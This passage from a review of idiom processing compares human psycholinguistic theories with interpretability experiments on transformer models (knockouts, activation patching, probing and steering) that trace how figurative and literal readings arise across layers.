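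The weakness matters for a search system whatever its cause, because the system relies only on the vectors. It might help to have an LLM replace the idiom with a plain paraphrase before the search, as AlexUNLP did with "dirty money". IdioLink would be a good test of this, since 40 of the 60 correct documents for an idiomatic query are already written in plain words.

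## How the two readings are computed inside a transformer

Psychologists have debated since the 1970s whether people who read "he kicked the bucket" reach the idiomatic meaning or the literal one first. Researchers can study a similar question in language models by switching off one part of the model partway through a sentence and seeing how the prediction changes. In small LLMs, these experiments suggest that the early layers retrieve the idiomatic reading while the literal one stays available, and that a preceding sentence can shift which reading the model favors. The evidence for early retrieval is fairly good, but the evidence that the two readings take separate routes through the model is weaker.

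### Which meaning people reach first

Bobrow and Bell (1973), in *On catching on to idiomatic expressions*, had 414 students read a series of ambiguous sentences, then a test sentence with both an idiomatic and a literal meaning. The students recorded which meaning they noticed first. More of them noticed the idiomatic meaning first when the earlier sentences had prepared them for idioms. Bobrow and Bell hypothesized that people have separate modes for processing idiomatic and literal language.

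In *Context and Literality in Idiom Processing*, Beck and Weber (2020) sort the early theories by the order in which people process the two meanings. In Bobrow and Bell's model, people try the literal meaning first. Under Gibbs's direct access hypothesis, they can retrieve the idiomatic meaning immediately, without having to work out the literal one. In a third theory, people process both meanings in parallel. The evidence for this theory comes from *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, in which Swinney and Cutler (1979) found that people recognised idioms as acceptable English phrases faster than matched ordinary phrases.

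Later results don't fit a simple race between two meanings. *When the Idiom Advantage Comes Up Short* (2021), an eye-tracking study, found that idioms were harder to process than matched literal phrases, perhaps because readers had to choose between two meanings. *Cognitive and Personality Components Underlying Spoken Idiom Comprehension in Context* describes the configuration hypothesis, under which people process an idiom word by word, like any other phrase, until they have enough information to recognise it. Other hybrid theories also allow the meanings of the individual words and the whole phrase to be active at the same time.

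### The running vector at each word

Almost all the language models in these comparisons are transformers. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers, and each token has a running vector that changes a little at every layer. Let $x_i^{\ell}$ be the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The first addition, $a_i^{\ell}$, comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each weighting the other tokens differently. The second addition, $m_i^{\ell}$, comes from a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector of the final token into a probability for every possible next word.

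In a model like Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can first recognise "kick the bucket" at "bucket", where attention brings in information from "kick".

### Literal translations and missing last words

In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) looked inside older transformers that translate English into seven European languages. They had the models translate about 37,000 MAGPIE sentences and counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of at least one of the idiom's key words. The models translated 76% to 82% of the idiomatic uses word for word, depending on the language.

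In the minority of cases where a model paraphrased the idiom, the idiom's tokens attended more to one another and less to the rest of the sentence than in literal uses. The model seemed to handle the phrase as a unit. This is a little surprising, since the surrounding words show whether a phrase is idiomatic.

Dankers and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict from the idiom's vectors whether the model would paraphrase it, and removed the information the classifiers used. On average, between 27% and 40% of an idiom's paraphrases turned into word-for-word translations. The Danish translation of "across the board", for example, now referred to a board of directors. But removing information about how common the idiom's words are had nearly the same effect, at 27% to 34%. The experiment shows that the paraphrases were easy to disrupt, but it is weaker evidence that the classifiers had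 found the information that makes a model treat a phrase as an idiom.

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied how models recall an idiom's wording. They collected 814 idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", and had GPT-2 and BERT predict that word. GPT-2 large predicted the last word correctly for 48% of the idioms. To see how the prediction formed, the researchers converted the running vector at each layer into next-word probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

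Models predicted the right word in two phases for idioms they knew. In GPT-2 large, the word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top by about layer 20, when its probability was still below 0.1, and its probability then climbed above 0.6 in the remaining layers. Haviv and colleagues concluded that the early layers retrieve the memorised word and the later ones add confidence. In GPT-2 medium, switching off most of the first MLP changed the prediction for all 100 idioms they tried, but doing so in upper layers rarely changed it.

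They did not repeat this intervention on ordinary sentences, so the first MLP may be necessary for any prediction. A model can also complete "a mountain out of a" without knowing what the idiom means.

### Forty words that reveal the reading

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly studies which meaning a model gives an idiom. It uses 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible, each in a sentence that stops just before a word that would reveal the meaning, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A model that has taken the phrase idiomatically should continue with a word like "old" or "sick", and one that has taken it literally with a word like "angry" or "mad".

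To find such words for every idiom, they had Llama 3.3 70B write two paraphrases, here "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". They then compared the scores that this model gave to each possible next word after the two paraphrases. The 20 words that the idiomatic paraphrase favoured most form the set $C_f$, and the 20 that the literal one favoured most form $C_l$. For a sentence $s$, the two scores are the total probabilities of these words:

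$$F(s) = \sum_{c \in C_f} p(c \mid s) \qquad\qquad L(s) = \sum_{c \in C_l} p(c \mid s)$$

The effect of an intervention is the change it causes in each score:

$$\Delta F = F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}} \qquad\qquad \Delta L = L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}$$

Some of the word sets are better than others. For "bend over backwards", the literal set includes "flexible" and "stiff", and the idiomatic set includes "eager" and "grateful". But for "up the creek", the idiomatic set includes "new", "long" and "day", which have little to do with being in trouble and make the scores noisier.

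The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Oh and colleagues repeated several of them on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 7B.

### Knocking out a part

A knockout removes the contribution of one part of the model. To knock out the attention sublayer in layer 1, for example, the researchers first run "He would kick the bucket because he was so" normally and record $F$ and $L$. They then run it again, replacing the sublayer's output at the tokens of "kick the bucket" with its average over all the idiom sentences. The rest of the model works as usual, but without the specific information this sublayer would have added.

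If $F$ falls from 0.45 to 0.15 and $L$ rises from 0.20 to 0.36, then $\Delta F$ is −0.30 and $\Delta L$ is +0.16. The starting values are invented, but the changes are the averages that Oh and colleagues found for this sublayer. Without the sublayer, the model shifted from the idiomatic reading towards the literal one.

Knocking out the MLPs in layers 0 to 2 also lowered $F$ substantially and raised $L$. From layer 4 on, knockouts at the idiom's tokens had almost no effect, probably because the relevant information had already passed to the words after the idiom. The result therefore doesn't show that the later layers are inactive.

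A knockout in an early layer could damage the processing of any phrase, so the researchers also tried it on the paraphrases. In layer 1, the damage was clearly smaller for "die" and "kick the container" than for "kick the bucket", which is good evidence that this layer has a role specific to idioms. In layer 0, knocking out the MLP harmed all three kinds of sentence, which supports the suspicion that the first MLP in GPT-2 medium matters for more than recalling idioms.

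Oh and colleagues also knocked out attention heads one at a time and picked 20 "idiomatic heads", whose removal most reliably lowered $F$ and raised $L$. Eighteen of them are in the first four layers. These heads may also have other functions, since attention heads often respond to several unrelated features, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out.

### Patching one sentence into another

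Activation patching replaces part of one run with the same part from another. For example, the researchers run "He would die because he was so" and save the vector at "because" after layer 7. Then they run "He would kick the bucket because he was so", overwrite the vector at the same point with the saved one, and let the later layers continue. If $F$ rises, the vector at "because" must carry information that influences whether the model's next word fits the idiomatic or the literal reading.

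The researchers chose "because" since it is the first word after the idiom. From about layer 4, the word's vector was more similar to the embedding of the idiomatic paraphrase than to that of the literal paraphrase. They suspected that the idiomatic reading reaches the end of the sentence through this word, while the literal reading takes a more direct path.

To test the direct path, they replaced the idiom's vectors but restored the original information at "because", so any change in the prediction had to come by another route. The table shows the largest average changes across the layers.

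| Vectors replaced | Taken from | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | idiomatic paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| "because" | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | idiomatic paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The last two rows are evidence for a direct path that favours the literal reading. Removing literal information from that path by overwriting the idiom with "die" changed the scores about twice as much as removing idiomatic information did.

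By the same reasoning, the path through "because" does not clearly favor either reading. Removing literal information there changed the scores by 0.17 and 0.09, and removing idiomatic information changed them by 0.10 and 0.13. But Oh and colleagues note that adding the idiomatic reading raised $F$ without lowering $L$ much, while adding the literal one lowered $F$ about as much as it raised $L$. They take this as a sign that the path already carried the idiomatic reading, which the literal one displaced. That is possible, but the differences are a few hundredths, so the similarity measurements are the better evidence for this path.

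The path is also only loosely "direct". It includes every route that bypasses "because", so information could still pass through "he" or "was" on its way to the last word.

In another patching test, the researchers copied the output of the early MLPs and the idiomatic heads from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. $F$ rose by 0.17 on average and $L$ fell by 0.29, whereas copying random components changed almost nothing. They conclude that these parts are enough to produce an idiomatic reading, but the change in $F$ varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.49. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, $F$ fell for more than a third of the idioms.

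The comparison with random components was also too easy, because 16 of the 20 random heads are in layer 4 or later, where changes at the idiom's tokens have little effect. Random heads from the first four layers would have been fairer.

### A sentence of context before the idiom

The sentences so far gave no clue to whether the phrase was idiomatic or literal. In the next experiments, a generated sentence came first to provide context. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests that the man is about to die, while "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests that he is about to kick something.

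The researchers repeated the knockouts in both contexts. The table shows the largest changes in the early layers.

| Part knocked out | Context | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | idiomatic | −0.62 | +0.66 |
| MLP | literal | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| Attention | idiomatic | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Attention | literal | −0.32 | +0.16 |

Knocking out the early layers lowered $F$ even after the sentence about the vending machine. The model was therefore still retrieving the idiomatic reading when the context called for the literal one. But the MLP knockout had a much smaller effect than in the idiomatic context, so the literal context already seems to weaken retrieval at this stage.

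The sizes are best compared with one another rather than read as percentages. If $L$ is a plain probability, +0.66 means 20 literal words had an average total probability of at least 0.66 after a sentence about a man struggling to breathe. That seems too high, so the researchers may have rescaled the scores without saying so.

In literal contexts, attention in the middle layers had the opposite role. Knocking it out in layers 3 to 7 raised $F$ and lowered $L$, so these layers normally push the model towards the literal reading. They appear to correct what the early layers retrieved.

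Another experiment tested whether attention uses the context to make this correction. In an attention head, each token has a query, and every earlier token has a key and a value. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the token's vector. Oh and colleagues kept the queries of the idiom's tokens but took the keys and values from a run with the opposite context, so that "kick the bucket" in effect attended to the vending machine instead of the rattling breath.

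Swapping the context shifted the prediction towards the reading that fitted the new context. When the original context was idiomatic, the swap had an effect in layer 0, with further peaks in layers 2, 3 and 6. When it was literal, the effect was in layers 2 to 6. Context therefore affects the idiom from the start, and the middle layers continue to adjust the reading.

This looks a little like the hybrid theories of human reading, in which both meanings can be active before the reader settles on one. But a transformer goes through all its layers at every word, so the order of its layers doesn't match the order of events in a reader's mind. Dankers and colleagues explicitly say they don't expect it to process idioms as people do.

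### The sentences that were left out

Oh and colleagues used a sentence in the context experiments only if $F$ was higher after the idiomatic context than after the literal one, and $L$ was higher after the literal context than after the idiomatic one. This makes sense for a study of how a model uses context, but it excludes the sentences on which the model failed to use it. The experiments therefore can't explain why models misread literal uses, or what causes the idiomatic bias that Almheiri and colleagues measured in much larger models.

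The same method could help explain why the model fails on the excluded sentences. If they showed normal retrieval in the early layers but no correction in the middle layers, the failure would be in the correction step. If the context had no effect even in layer 0, the model would be missing it from the start.

All 245 idioms have a plausible literal meaning, so the results may not hold for a phrase like "by and large", which is hardly ever used literally. The scores also allow only one idiomatic meaning per phrase, although "break the ice" can mean starting a conversation or easing tension.

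Oh and colleagues acknowledge that knockouts and patches in general can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour there may be misleading. The parts that patching identifies can also change with the dataset, the score and the pair of inputs, as they did in several studies cited in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). Here, patching with a different literal paraphrase, such as "kick the pail", might identify somewhat different heads and paths.

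### Evidence from other models

The early retrieval of idioms has independent support. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied eight idioms in Google's Gemma 2 2B and learned of the work by Oh and colleagues only after finishing his own. He compared the vector at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with the one at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4 their cosine similarity was about 0.6, while it was below 0.45 for variants such as "a slice of cake".

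He then patched parts of these variants into the original sentence to find which connections between words the idiomatic meaning depends on. Most of the important connections were in layers 0 to 2, and nearly all the computation took place at the idiom's last word. His patching experiments stopped at layer 4 or 5, so they could not have found anything in later layers, but the similarity scores also suggest that the change happens early.

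One attention head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms. It seems to use a separate match for each idiom rather than respond to a general sign that a phrase is an idiom. The query for "bucket" matched the key for "kicked" much better than the key for "missed", and the query for "boat" matched the key for "missed" much better than the key for "kicked". This fits the idea that a model has to memorise idioms one by one.

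A newer study found less agreement between two models, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, trained simple classifiers to tell 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 ordinary ones using each layer's vectors. For Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16 (counting the input as layer 0). For Gemma 3 1B, it peaked at 85% at the input and fell to about chance by the last layer.

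At the input, attention has not yet combined any words, so the classifier for Gemma must have relied on which words the sentences contain. The idiomatic and ordinary sentences used different phrases, such as "bite the bullet" and "the dog is outside". There were also only 40 sentences. A better test would use the same phrase in both readings, as DICE does.

Researchers can also use activation steering, as in the MIDI experiments, to make a model more likely to write idioms. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took their steering direction from the difference between idiomatic sentences and literal image captions. Steering raised the share of Qwen3-8B's English continuations that contained an idiom from 5.2% to 19.4%. Directions learned in one language often worked in another. But a direction that separates idioms from image captions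 may not be the one a model uses to distinguish the idiomatic and literal readings of "kick the bucket".
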